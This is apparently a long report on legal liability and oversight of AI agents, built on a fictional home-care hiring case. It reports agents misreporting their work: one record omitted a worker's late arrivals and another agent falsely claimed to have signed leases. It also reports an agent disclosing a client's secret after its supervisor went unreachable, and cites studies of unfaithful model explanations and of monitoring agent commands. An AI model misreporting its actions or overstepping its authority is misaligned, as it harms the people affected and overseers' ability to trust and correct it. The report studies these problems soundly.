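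Even when an AIC is well funded, the member is liable if it used the AIC for fraud or a willful violation of law, or if it allowed business that it knew or should have known was outside the AIC's stated purpose. "Willful" here includes violations that the member didn't recognize but should have. The member also remains liable for its own conduct under other law. For example, if the member had set up the agent to compare only names, the client could sue the member directly for that carelessness.

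To be adequately capitalized, an AIC must be able to continue in business, have sufficient capital for the kind of business it does, and be able to pay its debts as they fall due. Its assets must also exceed its liabilities plus a minimum amount set by the secretary of state, and it must hold at least that minimum in cash or close equivalents. Suppose the minimum is $200,000. On the day the agent chose the aide, the AIC had $250,000 in cash and no debts, so it passed the numerical tests. The client could still argue that $250,000 was not sufficient for a business whose mistakes can leave people needing care for life. The draft does not make clear whether insurance counts. If the court decides the AIC had enough capital, the liability shield remains in place and the client is still $750,000 short.

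The client may be able to recover the rest under sections 81-402 and 81-403. The member must add capital "as necessary to keep the AIC adequately capitalized", and the client's judgment makes her a creditor, so she can enforce this duty on the AIC's behalf. After the insurer pays its $1 million, the AIC still owes her $1 million and has $250,000. It needs assets of just over $1.2 million to be adequately capitalized again, so the member has to add about $950,000. That covers the remaining $750,000 owed to the client and the $200,000 needed to restore the minimum.

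| | The policy pays $1 million | The policy excludes the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The shield holds | Client collects $1.25 million; member adds nothing | Client collects $250,000; member adds nothing |
| The member must add capital | Client collects $2 million; member adds about $950,000 | Client collects $2 million; member adds about $1.95 million |

Read literally, the draft makes the judgment trigger the duty to add capital, which defeats the member's limited liability. The member would object that the draft can't mean this. Owners need limited liability only when their company can't pay its debts, and an AIC that can't pay its debts is never adequately capitalized, so a duty with no upper limit would remove the protection whenever it was needed. The member could also point out that, under section 81-303, it is not liable for the AIC's debts even "by way of contribution".

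The client would answer that section 81-403 plainly makes the $950,000 the member's own debt. She could add that the draft counts "contingent liabilities", meaning debts that depend on a future event such as losing a lawsuit, so lawsuits must be meant to affect the calculation.

The client has the better argument from the text, but the purpose favors the member. The principal drafter, John Mark Zeberkiewicz, told Spotlight Delaware that an AIC would resemble any limited liability company, whose owners are "not automatically liable" for its debts. A court might compromise by limiting the duty to ordinary business losses or to the minimum amount of capital, but neither limit is in the draft. Legislators could settle the question with one sentence before they introduce the bill.

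The member might try to avoid paying by dissolving the AIC as soon as it hears of the injury. After dissolution, the draft limits what claimants can collect from the member to the assets it received from the AIC. To collect more, the client would have to argue that the duty to add capital had already arisen on the day she was hurt, when her claim was a contingent liability. It is also unclear whether a $2 million claim with an even chance of success would count as $2 million, as $1 million, or as nothing until the verdict.

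Another clause, section 81-704, could make the duty to add capital circular. It requires the AIC to reimburse its member for amounts the member incurs in lawsuits because of its role, unless the claim arises from disloyalty, carelessness toward the AIC, or an improper payout of profits. Those exceptions don't include the duty to add capital, so a member forced to pay $950,000 into the AIC could in theory ask for it back, although a court would probably find a reason to refuse. The member could more plausibly claim its legal fees, which the AIC would have to pay from the same $250,000 that the client hopes to collect.

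A member with a duty to add capital can add only what it has, and it may itself be an LLC with few assets. An applicant must prove that it is adequately capitalized when it applies, but the draft does not require it to stay that way. The AIC can pay out its profits every month as long as it remains adequately capitalized afterward. A profitable AIC might therefore have little more than the minimum when somebody is hurt, because it has already paid its past earnings to owners whom the client can't reach.

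### The case for the bill

*Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) is the main public defense of the bill. Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's secretary of state, and John Nay founded Norm Ai, the firm leading the partnership developing the framework. They argue that a ban on autonomous companies would fail and the activity would move offshore, out of reach of the courts. They say a legal entity would instead give injured people "a defined target to which responsibility and damages can attach", along with a log of what the agent did. Patrick Callahan, who chairs the subcommittee, says agents are already making transactions with no clear party to hold accountable.

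In the care case, though, an injured client can already sue the company that uses the agent, and all the company's assets are available to pay the claim. If a large care company moved its agent into an AIC with $250,000, the client would be worse off. But the company could already move the agent into an ordinary LLC, which would be worse still for the client because it has no minimum capital, no duty to add more, and no duty to record what the agent does. Whether the bill helps injured people therefore depends on what the participants would have done without it. Zeberkiewicz says the incentive to join is the chance to test an autonomous entity with a liability shield, which suggests he expects the bill to attract businesses that want more protection than they have now.

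In articles from 2014 and 2015, the law professor Shawn Bayern argued that someone could use ordinary company law to set up an LLC with no human members. The founder would create an LLC, sign an operating agreement that commits it to follow the decisions of software, and then resign as its only member. Many state laws dissolve an LLC that has had no members for a certain time, often 90 days, but Bayern argued that in some states the operating agreement can override this rule. Other scholars doubt that courts would accept such an arrangement.

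In a related 2023 essay, Nay claimed that nothing in several states' laws clearly prevents an AI agent from running a company without a human in charge. Patibanda-Sanchez, however, had told Delaware's AI commission that an agent probably could not start an LLC because of the "human touches" in the state's rules, Government Technology reports. The two positions are compatible, since Bayern's founder is a human who leaves only after starting the LLC. If Bayern is right, an injured person could face a company with no owner to ask for more money. An AIC, by contrast, dissolves if it has no member.

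*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes the "Algorithmic Corporation", or A-corp, an entity that humans own and AIs run and that is much like the AIC. Its main purpose is to tie each agent's actions to a human owner, so that someone harmed by one of millions of agents can find out who is behind it. The AIC does this less directly, because its member can be another company. The draft requires a named individual as the applicant's point of contact, but that does not make the person liable for the AIC's debts.

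### Objections and the latest status

Critics disagree about whether the liability shield is too weak or too strong. Jenkins (2026), in *Alternative Entities*, reports that Ann Lipton, a corporate law professor, questions whether an AIC would provide the intended protection. The duty to add capital and the member's liability for its own conduct are good reasons to share her doubt. Jenkins asks why anyone would want to protect the owners of Skynet, the murderous AI in the *Terminator* films. The most direct answer is that limited liability encourages people to invest in risky businesses that may turn out to be useful. Limited liability is easier to justify when the loss falls on a lender or supplier, who can charge more for the risk, than when it falls on the client, who can't charge for it. Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman made the same argument about corporations in general in 1991, and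 proposed that shareholders should pay for the injuries their companies cause.

Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, thinks the shield is too generous and that its supporters have not sufficiently justified it, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). Baker's and Lipton's criticisms could both turn out to be right. If courts enforce the duty to add capital, the member has little protection, and if they don't, a business can cause a $2 million injury with $250,000 at risk. A business deciding whether to join and an insurer setting a premium would have to guess whether a court would enforce the duty.

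The objection with the most political weight comes from James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Oversight Committee. On October 26, 2026, he wrote to Governor Matt Meyer asking for documents on safety assessments and on the industry's involvement. According to TechSpot, he is concerned that putting an AI in charge could protect owners and investors from liability for harmful actions, and he warned that the inquiry could lead to federal legislation restricting state AI initiatives. Supporters can reply that the bill wouldn't excuse bad owners, because owners remain liable for fraud and for their own wrongdoing. That reply doesn't cover the case where a careful owner's agent injures someone and the AIC can't pay.

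Comer's question about the industry's role is fair. Stan (2026), in *Delaware AIC*, points out that the official who would run the sandbox and the founder of the firm building its framework wrote the public case for the bill. The state also has a financial interest. According to Spotlight Delaware, Patibanda-Sanchez told a June meeting that a new type of entity would be "a huge benefit to our state's revenues". Company taxes and fees already bring in more than $2 billion a year, about a third of the state's revenue. At the draft's annual tax of $1,000, adding 1% to that would take 20,000 AICs, so the money would matter only if AICs became common after the trial.

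The public would see little of how the trial was going. Quinn (2026) points out in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* that the draft exempts what participants submit to the state from public-records law. The committee must publish a final report, but interim reports are optional. The exemption does not stop an injured person from demanding an AIC's own records in a lawsuit, but she would first need to know that an AIC was involved. In the care case, the injured person had dealt only with the agency and the aide.

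Quinn reported on November 19, 2026, that the bill was still a draft. Meyer's office had said in October that it was reviewing Comer's letter. Representative Cyndie Romer, who sits on the subcommittee, told Spotlight Delaware that the legislature would not consider the proposal until 2027. Because the proposal imposes a tax, it would need votes from three-fifths of the members of each house.

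## Human review before the agent acts

An injured client may never collect most of what a court awards her, so a company helps her more by catching its agent's mistake before the aide arrives. The usual method is prior review, in which a person approves the agent's decision before it takes effect. A company can require approval for everything the agent does, for acts above some threshold, or only when the agent is unsure. It can also set hard limits, which block an act without human review.

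### What each form of review catches

If a manager has to approve every act, filling the vacancy in the care case produces about fifty requests, because the agent screens 40 applicants, interviews 8, orders a report, makes an offer and schedules a visit. The manager would probably notice the mix-up if a request showed the date of birth on the aide's application next to the one on the report, but she couldn't if it showed only "background check: clear". She might also catch the $32 wage and the promise of a nurse if she could read the agent's emails before it sent them. But if the supplier had filed the other woman's history under the aide's own name and date of birth, the manager would see two matching dates and approve.

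A threshold reduces the number of requests. One based on money is the easiest to set. It would stop the $32 offer but miss the wrong aide, because $22 an hour is the normal wage. A threshold based on irreversibility works only if the company applies it at the right step. The company can usually withdraw an offer or end a job, so hiring looks reversible, but it can't undo an injury during a visit.

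Contact with a vulnerable person is the best threshold for human review in the care case, because a manager would then have to approve any new aide for a client with dementia. The review has to cover each new placement as well as the hire. Otherwise the company could hire an aide to clean houses, and its scheduling agent could later send her, without review, to bathe someone who can't report abuse.

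Escalation depends on the agent recognizing that something is wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code, the company's programming agent, stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This gives some reason for optimism, though Anthropic adds that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments. In the care case, the matching names give the agent no reason to escalate. The unanswered reference calls should prompt the agent to escalate, but most of the models in Andon Labs' replays recommended hiring an applicant whose references they could not reach.

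Escalation also fails if nobody answers. Zingage's agent tried to reach the on-call administrator about the client who had fallen, got no response, and notified the client's son anyway.

A hard limit is a rule that ordinary software enforces from outside the model. A wage cap of $22 stops the $32 offer, and a rule that blocks offers when the dates of birth differ works even the one time the model doesn't compare them. Andon Labs set a hard limit by requiring at least one confirmed reference, which kept the doubtful applicant out of the shop.

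The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, describes a strict form of advance human review at Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company with a payroll agent. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a digital credential stating which records the agent may use and the most it may transfer. Secure hardware then blocks anything outside those terms. The cap limits the size of a mistake, but a wrong payment below it still goes through.

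A language model sometimes skips an instruction, so telling the agent never to pay more than $22 is not a hard limit. Hard limits don't cover situations nobody anticipated, and some promises, such as the one about the nurse, are difficult to write as a fixed rule. The supplier's mix-up would probably go undetected in all four forms of review. To catch it, the company would need evidence from another source, such as the aide's fingerprints or a conversation with a former employer.

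### What a review is worth

Whether a review is worth its cost depends on how often the agent makes a mistake, how much a mistake costs, and how many mistakes the reviewer catches. Let *p* be the probability that a decision is wrong, *L* the loss from a wrong decision, *d* the share of wrong decisions that the reviewer catches, and *c* the cost of one review. On average, a review prevents a loss of *p* × *d* × *L*, so it pays when

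*c* < *p* × *d* × *L*

Suppose, using fictional figures, that 0.5% of an agent's hires are bad and that a bad hire causes an average loss of $200,000. The expected loss is then 0.005 × $200,000, or $1,000 per hire. A reviewer who catches 40% of bad hires prevents $400 of that, far more than the $25 a review costs. If reviewers start approving decisions with little scrutiny and catch only 2%, each review prevents $20, which is less than it costs. The $1,000 is much higher than the $4 per hire in the earlier negligence example because it covers every kind of bad hire, while the $4 covered only confusion between two people.

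But the business may not bear the whole loss. Some injured clients can't prove their case, and others win more than the business and its insurer can pay. If the business bears only 5% of the loss, a careful review worth $400 to everyone together is worth only $20 to the business.

| Reviewer catches | Business bears | Worth to everyone | Worth to the business |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% of bad hires | All of the loss | $400 | $400 |
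| 2% of bad hires | All of the loss | $20 | $20 |
| 40% of bad hires | 5% of the loss | $400 | $20 |
| 2% of bad hires | 5% of the loss | $20 | $1 |

A business that bears the whole loss should pay for a $25 review if the reviewer catches more than 2.5% of bad hires, but one that bears only 5% of the loss should do so only if the reviewer catches more than half. Making companies pay for the injuries they cause can therefore lead them to review hires even when no rule requires it, provided they have the money or insurance to pay.

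Review takes up the reviewer's time, and she will sometimes reject a good aide. It also delays hiring. If a hire waits for approval over a weekend, a client may have nobody to help them out of bed.

### Whether reviewers catch mistakes

The catch rate is the hardest of these numbers to know, and researchers doubted that it was high well before AI agents arrived. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, reviewed 41 such policies and concluded that the vast majority of research suggests people can't reliably oversee algorithms. He argued that policies that rely on such oversight create a false sense of security and make vendors and policymakers less accountable for the harm algorithms cause. He would require an agency to show evidence that its form of oversight works before it adopts an algorithm.

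Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argued that a person who works with an automated system can take the blame when it fails, even if that person had little control over it. This protects the system, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its speed sensors iced up and the autopilot disconnected, leaving a surprised crew to fly the plane. Much of the public criticism fell on the pilots. The criminal charge against the safety driver of Uber's test car fits the same pattern.

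Reviewers can fail by trusting a machine too much or too little. A manager who ignores a correct warning about an aide does as much harm as one who accepts a false "clear". *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw a wrong answer from an AI, and judges in Kentucky who adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations but gradually returned to their earlier practice.

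*No Thoughts Just AI*, a 2025 experiment by Kyra Wilson, Aylin Caliskan and colleagues, asked 528 people to choose candidates for 16 occupations. Some of them received recommendations from a simulated AI that favored one racial group. According to the summary in *BiasLab* (2026), people without AI advice chose from each group at equal rates, while those with a biased AI chose the candidates it favored up to 90% of the time. The researchers controlled the quality of the résumés, so following the AI rarely meant choosing someone plainly worse. A reviewer in the care case has an easier task in one respect, because she can see the error when two dates of birth differ.

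*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), a study of recruiting at the Danish job site Jobindex, describes an earlier experiment in which Fabrizio Dell'Acqua gave 181 professional recruiters 44 résumés each, with AI advice of varying quality. It reports that the more experienced recruiters benefited from lower-quality AI. With higher-quality AI, they did worse than inexperienced recruiters, which Dell'Acqua called "falling asleep at the wheel".

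If the same thing happens with agents, a better agent makes review less valuable in two ways, because the agent makes fewer mistakes and its reviewers catch a smaller share of them. In the fictional example, halving both the mistake rate and the share caught would cut the value of a review from $400 to $100.

Distrust of AI may not do much to protect reviewers from its bias. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* cites a study in which recruiters trusted recommendations from human experts more than those from AI. But Wilson and colleagues found that an AI's bias could influence people even when they thought its recommendations were poor.

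At Jobindex, recruiters analyze the job advertisement themselves, assess the AI's recommendations, and add candidates from their own searches. This arrangement is promising because recruiters who have done part of the work can compare the AI's answer with their own, while a manager who only clicks "approve" has nothing to compare it with.

### How often people approve agents' actions unread

The best measurements of how people review agents come from programming. Claude Code can run commands on a user's computer, and it used to ask for permission by default. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so the high rate alone doesn't prove that people are careless.

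Anthropic ran a test with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, it replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it was measuring. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%) and worked equally well regardless of session length.

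These results also suggest that human review adds little after a good automated check. The check missed 116 commands, and the testers refused only 6 of those, about 5%. A person who knew that software had already approved a command might be even less careful.

Anthropic sells this product and benefits if customers interrupt it less often. The testers worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a manager responsible for clients. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, accepts that people tire of confirming actions but points out that the automated check let through 11% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems.

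Users examine some requests more closely than others. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Some of those rejections are presumably matters of taste, but plans arrive less often than permission requests and give users something to disagree with. A care company could do the same by asking its manager to approve one complete file for each aide instead of fifty separate steps.

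The decline over a session also means a company may catch more mistakes by reviewing fewer decisions. In the fictional example, 1,000 hires include 5 bad ones. If managers review every hire for $25 each and catch 5% of the bad ones, the company spends $25,000 and catches an average of 0.25 bad hires. If simple rules instead pick out 100 hires with warning signs, including 3 of the 5 bad ones, managers can spend four times as long on each file, at $100. If they catch 40% of those three, the company spends $10,000 and catches an average of 1.2 bad hires.

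Experienced Claude Code users seem to have moved away from approving each step. Anthropic found that new users let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that good oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, not approving every action.

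That works well in programming, where people can usually undo a mistake. In home care, a manager can intervene during the days between the offer and the first visit, but after that she may not learn that anything is wrong until the client is hurt.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, including those that recruit workers. Article 14 mainly requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. These overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, override or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

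Article 26 would require the deployer, here a care company, to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority" and to give them the support they need. A receptionist who isn't allowed to reject the agent's choices would not qualify. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows no changes to either article in the amendments of July 2026.

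The amendments postponed the duties for recruitment systems to December 2027 and set August 2, 2028, as the start date for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. The amending regulation, published on the official legal website EUR-Lex, attributes the delay to late technical standards and late appointments of national authorities. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one standard, on quality management. Companies therefore still have little official guidance on what counts as effective oversight.

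Some agents may avoid the rules for longer. A type of system that is already on the market before a cut-off date can stay there without extra duties until its design changes significantly. Replacing the underlying model might count as such a change, and Andon Market's agent appears to have changed models within a few months.

The Act does not require a person to approve each hire, but it is much stricter about remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition. At least two qualified people must normally confirm a match separately before the deployer acts on it. The agent in the care case also treated two records as the same person's, but the two-person rule would not apply because the agent relied on her name rather than her face.

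*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns Article 14 into questions that recruiters and developers can answer, such as whether a reviewer can correct the system's interpretation of a résumé and how the system records overrides. These questions are useful, but a company could answer many of them well and still have a reviewer who catches no errors.

A reviewer also has to know which mistakes to look for. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) applies its oversight framework to a system that scores recorded job interviews from 0 to 100. The risk it lists for that task is unfair discrimination, meaning that the system rates applicants below their real suitability. Reviewers prepared only for that risk would look for good applicants with low scores, not for dangerous applicants with clean files, like the aide in the care case.

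### What Singapore recommends

Singapore's voluntary framework recommends human approval before high-stakes or irreversible acts, when the agent behaves unusually, and at any other points users choose. It appeared on January 22, 2026, and *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos*, a summary by the law firm CMS, calls it the first of its kind. IMDA expanded it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies.

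IMDA's examples of high-stakes acts include final decisions in healthcare and anything that may trigger liability, so an offer to a home care aide would need approval. But its examples of irreversible acts include sending communications. Read literally, that would require a manager to approve each of the 23 texts Zingage's agent sent at night to fill a single shift, and she would soon stop reading them.

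Dayos, a company in one of IMDA's case studies, solved this problem by sorting its internal IT requests into three tiers based on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles 60% of requests alone, including password resets, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. Another 30% need an engineer's approval, and the agent does not handle the remaining 10%. A care company could put texts about vacant shifts in the first tier and a new aide's first visit in the second.

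To make approval effective, IMDA also suggests keeping requests short, stating the risk in them, and possibly requiring reviewers to write down a reason before approving a high-risk act. X0PA, a recruitment software company, keeps people in charge of shortlisting and final selection and trains them to recognize typical mistakes, such as misreading an unusual career.

Companies should also track how often reviewers reject or change the agent's decisions and how quickly they respond, because few rejections and fast responses may indicate rubber-stamping. But a good agent also produces few rejections. If an average of 5 in every 1,000 proposed hires are bad, a reviewer who catches 40% of them would still find none in a batch of 1,000 more than one time in eight, compared with about nine times in ten for a careless reviewer who catches 2%.

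A company would learn more about its reviewers by planting errors. If it put 50 fake files with mismatched dates among the real ones, the careful reviewer would catch about 20 and the careless one about 1. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends including cases known to be wrong in reviewers' training, and a company could also use those cases to test reviewers.

IMDA advises companies to deny an action by default if the human supervisor is unreachable. That default is right for hiring an aide, which can wait until morning, but less clearly right in an emergency. Applied to every action, it would have stopped Zingage's agent from telling a client's secret to her son, but also from arranging a wellness check for a woman who had just fallen. Companies need to choose the safer default for each kind of action in advance.

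### Whether the law should require a human decision

Supporters of requiring a human decision can point out that a person may notice things no rule covers. A manager might wonder why an experienced aide's former employers never call back, and call them again. A named decision-maker also gives regulators someone to question, as England's registered managers do.

Requiring a human decision could also help an injured client win her case, even if it rarely prevented an injury. A company is vicariously liable for a manager who carelessly approves a bad hire, but perhaps not for an agent's isolated mistake.

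Opponents object to the cost of human review. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the AI Act already demands too much of high-risk systems and that the postponement only gave Brussels more time. Care companies would pass some of the cost of extra reviewers on to clients, many of whom already struggle to pay for help. The objection is persuasive for routine scheduling but much weaker for a new aide's first placement with a vulnerable client. On the fictional figures, a reviewer who caught just 5% of bad hires would prevent $50 of losses for each $25 review.

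Human review prevents less loss once the company has installed hard limits and automated checks. If these removed 89% of bad hires, as Anthropic's check did with dangerous commands, the remaining expected loss would be $110 per hire. A reviewer who caught 40% of the rest would prevent $44 of that loss, for a net gain of $25, while one who caught 5% would prevent only $5.50. A company should therefore install the automatic checks first. Whether it should then add a reviewer depends mostly on whether that person pays attention, which the company can test.

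The scapegoat objection is harder to answer. If an aide injures a client, the company can discipline the manager who approved the hire, and the agent's developer can argue in court that the manager should have caught the mistake. So the developer has a reason to want an approval step whether or not it works, which is close to what Elish described. Andon Labs' staff seem to have checked only whether they could defend their agent's recommendation to dismiss a worker, and a manager with less time and power would probably check even less.

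A useful legal requirement would therefore have to cover the conditions of the review as well as the signature. It would give the manager the power to refuse and access to the original documents, require the company to test how many planted errors she catches, and limit her workload. If reviewing a file properly takes ten minutes, a manager with sixty offers to approve each day needs ten hours, and the company that gave her the job should be held responsible for the ones she didn't read.

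## Records and outside checks after the agent has acted

If nobody reviews a hire beforehand, the company has to find its agent's mistakes afterward, from its own records or from an outsider who notices them. Suppose the aide in the care case makes her first visit three days after accepting the offer. If the company discovers the mix-up on the second day, it only has to cancel the job before it starts and find another aide. By the tenth day, the client may already have a broken wrist, and the records mainly help show who should pay.

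### What an action log has to contain

An action log lets other people reconstruct what an agent saw, decided and did. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends recording the whole chain of events, including intermediate outputs and messages between agents. AIUC-1, the standard that the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company uses to audit agents, makes this mandatory. The easiest mistake is to save the agent's conclusion without the material it was based on. If the log contains only "background check: clear", a reviewer can't tell whether the agent checked the right person.

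| What to record | In the care case |
|---|---|
| Inputs | The aide's application, with her date of birth and past addresses |
| The check as received | The supplier's full report, not the agent's summary of it |
| Identifiers compared | First and last names matched; no comparison of dates of birth |
| Instruction in force | The exact text that governed the agent that day |
| Model version | The name and release of the model, with its settings |
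| Tool call | The command that sent the offer, with the wage and the recipient |
| Time | When each step happened, by a clock the agent can't change |

Together, these entries can show whether nobody told the agent to compare dates of birth, the agent skipped the comparison, or the supplier mixed up the two women. Most of the client's claims depend on which of these happened.

The model version matters because models behave differently, as Andon Labs found when it replayed its dismissal scenario. Press accounts disagree on which version of Claude recommended the real dismissal. A company that knows the version and has saved the inputs can rerun the same hire a thousand times. If the model skips the comparison in 1 run, the company has a decent argument that the error was a rare slip, but if that happens in 200 runs, somebody should have noticed during testing. The company should run this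 test soon after the injury, because developers retire old models.

An agent's own notes can leave out important facts, so ordinary software outside the model should write the log, ideally the same software that carries out the agent's commands. According to TechFeed, Luna's formal record left out most of the dismissed worker's late arrivals, which made the worker look far more punctual than they were.

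### Why the agent's explanation is weak evidence

An agent asked months later why it hired the aide may, as with a dismissal, give a plausible reason that isn't the real one. The model can read whatever notes the software stored, but it has no access to the computation that produced the decision.

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues tested the explanations that language models give for their answers. They gave the models multiple-choice examples in which the correct answer was always "A", which pushed them toward "A" on new questions. The models justified their wrong answers with plausible arguments that almost never mentioned the pattern. An agent that favored an applicant for a bad reason could likewise cite her experience as the reason for its choice.

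An agent can also be wrong about what it did. According to the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, Luna made false claims about signing leases and ordering products. Andon Labs had signed the lease. A document can easily disprove a claim like that, but no document records a model's real reason for preferring one applicant.

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. That text is better evidence than an explanation written months later, but it is still incomplete. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic put hints in questions and found that when Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint in its reasoning only about a quarter of the time. A company should keep the reasoning text, but a court should give more weight to the report the agent received and the command it sent.

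### Making a log hard to alter

The company that keeps the log is also the likely defendant, so an injured client has reason to worry that someone might edit it. A standard protection uses a hash function, which turns any text into a short code that changes completely if a single character of the text changes. The logging software calculates each entry's code from the entry itself and the code before it:

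*code*ₙ = H(*entry*ₙ, *code*ₙ₋₁)

If an employee later edits entry 12 to add a comparison of dates of birth, that entry's code changes, and so does the code of every entry after it. The employee could recalculate them all, so the company also has to send the latest code to an outsider, such as its insurer, every night. Any rewritten history would then not match the code the insurer holds.

This method shows that nobody has changed the log since the insurer received the code, but not that the log was accurate or complete to begin with. To check that, an investigator needs records from other companies. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) points out that the provider of an outside tool sees only the part of an agent's work that passes through its service. In the care case that part could be decisive, because the background check supplier's copy of the report would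 show whether it already contained the wrong history.

Logs also have to be kept until somebody needs them. When the EU AI Act's rules for hiring systems start to apply, employers will have to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. US federal rules require most private employers to keep hiring records for one year. But an injured person in California generally has two years to sue, so a company that kept its logs only for the European minimum could, in many places, lawfully delete them before it learned of her claim. American courts can penalize a company for destroying evidence once it expects a lawsuit, but they have much less basis for penalizing one that never recorded the evidence. Legislators who want these cases decided on the facts therefore need to require companies to create logs.

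### What developers disclose about their agents

A care company can keep only the records that its agent product makes available. Staufer and colleagues indexed 30 widely used agents and looked for public information on what customers can see. They found that 10 provide detailed traces of their actions and reasoning, and 6 show a summary of the reasoning without detailed traces of tool use. Another 12 offer no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user reaches a limit.

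Information about safety is scarcer. The index has eight safety fields for each of its 30 agents, and 135 of the 240 are empty. Developers disclose no results from internal safety tests for 25 of the agents. Agents sold to businesses have the largest share of empty fields, at 66%, compared with 44% for chat products.

A test may have been run even where the index has an empty field. The researchers used public sources, stopped at the end of 2025, and received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents. A business customer may also get documents that the public never sees. More importantly for home care, the index leaves out specialized agents, so it doesn't cover scheduling products such as Zingage's or Phoebe's. The index is good evidence that buyers can't rely on published information, and a care company should put access to complete logs in its contract before it switches an agent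 on.

### How an outsider can identify an agent

The aide, the client's family and the supplier all deal with the care company's agent from outside. They need to know that it is an AI agent, whom it acts for and what it is allowed to do.

For 21 of the 30 agents, Staufer and colleagues found no documented practice of telling people by default that they are dealing with an AI. Developers who sell agent platforms to businesses generally expect the customer to do this. Websites can also have trouble recognizing agents. Seven agents publish stable technical details that let a website identify them, while six present themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser.

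ChatGPT Agent was the only product in the index that signed its web requests. OpenAI holds a secret key and publishes a matching public one. Each request carries a signature that only the secret key can produce, and the website checks the signature with the public key. A valid signature proves the request came from ChatGPT Agent but doesn't by itself identify the business behind the request.

In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) propose identity binding, which means verifying the identity of a person or company and then linking it to an agent or its actions. They compare this to a car's license plate, which a passerby can write down without learning the driver's name. One of their examples is tagging an agent's internet phone calls with the identity of whoever controls it. The identity doesn't have to be public, because a trusted intermediary could hold it and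 release it for a lawsuit.

An identifier should also distinguish one running copy of an agent from another. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) compares this to identifying a particular Boeing 747 as well as the type of aircraft. It finds the case for such identifiers strongest where AI systems make payments or contact real people, and a hiring agent does both. Two copies of the same agent may serve different agencies under different instructions, so the aide could not tell from the product's name alone which agency had offered her the job.

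Standards bodies are working on the technical part. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced an initiative on standards for AI agents. Its cybersecurity center also published a concept paper on how organizations could identify agents, control their permissions and trace their actions. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which published the signature method that ChatGPT Agent uses, has a group working on how automated visitors can identify themselves to websites. These standards are voluntary, and early adopters have to implement them before they get much benefit, because an identifier is useless if nobody recognizes it.

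### The "legal attribution gap"

*Law at the Speed of AI*, published by Blycha and colleagues in November 2026, argues that existing technical protocols can establish that an agent exists and has technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly gave it authority. The paper calls this the "legal attribution gap" and sets out six questions that the law must be able to answer for every act of an agent. The right-hand column here applies them to the care case.

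| Question | In the care case |
|---|---|
| For whom does the agent act? | The care company |
| Did that person have authority for the act, and did the agent receive it? | The company could hire aides, but had limited the agent to $22 an hour |
| Did that person have legal capacity? | Yes, though a client with dementia who used her own agent might not |
| What rights and obligations follow? | Wages for the aide, and care for the client, perhaps from a nurse |
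| Can anyone enforce them? | The aide probably can; the family's claim may depend on what it signed |
| Who is liable for any harm, and for how much? | It depends on why the agent accepted the report and what the injury cost |

Blycha and colleagues want to get answers as fast as agents act, so they propose the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA). A registry ties each agent to a legal person, and software checks the agent's acts against machine-readable legal terms as the agent works. People could use AULA to answer the first two questions almost instantly, and it could have blocked the $32 offer.

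Liability is different because it depends on facts that don't exist when the agent acts. On the day of the hire, nobody had been hurt, and no registry could have recorded what share of the fault a jury would later assign to the aide. The paper lists leftover common-law liability among the limits of its design. A registry would still save the client time by identifying the company, but in home care the family usually knows which company sent the aide. It would help much more against an unknown caller.

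### Sampling audits

A sampling audit, which checks a random selection of past decisions, works well for common errors but often misses rare ones. If 0.5% of the agent's hires are bad, as in the earlier fictional example, an auditor who reads 100 files has only a 39% chance of seeing a bad hire (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰). She would need to read 598 files for a 95% chance. If the agent confuses two people only once in 10,000 hires, she would need to read about 30,000 files for the same chance of seeing that error.

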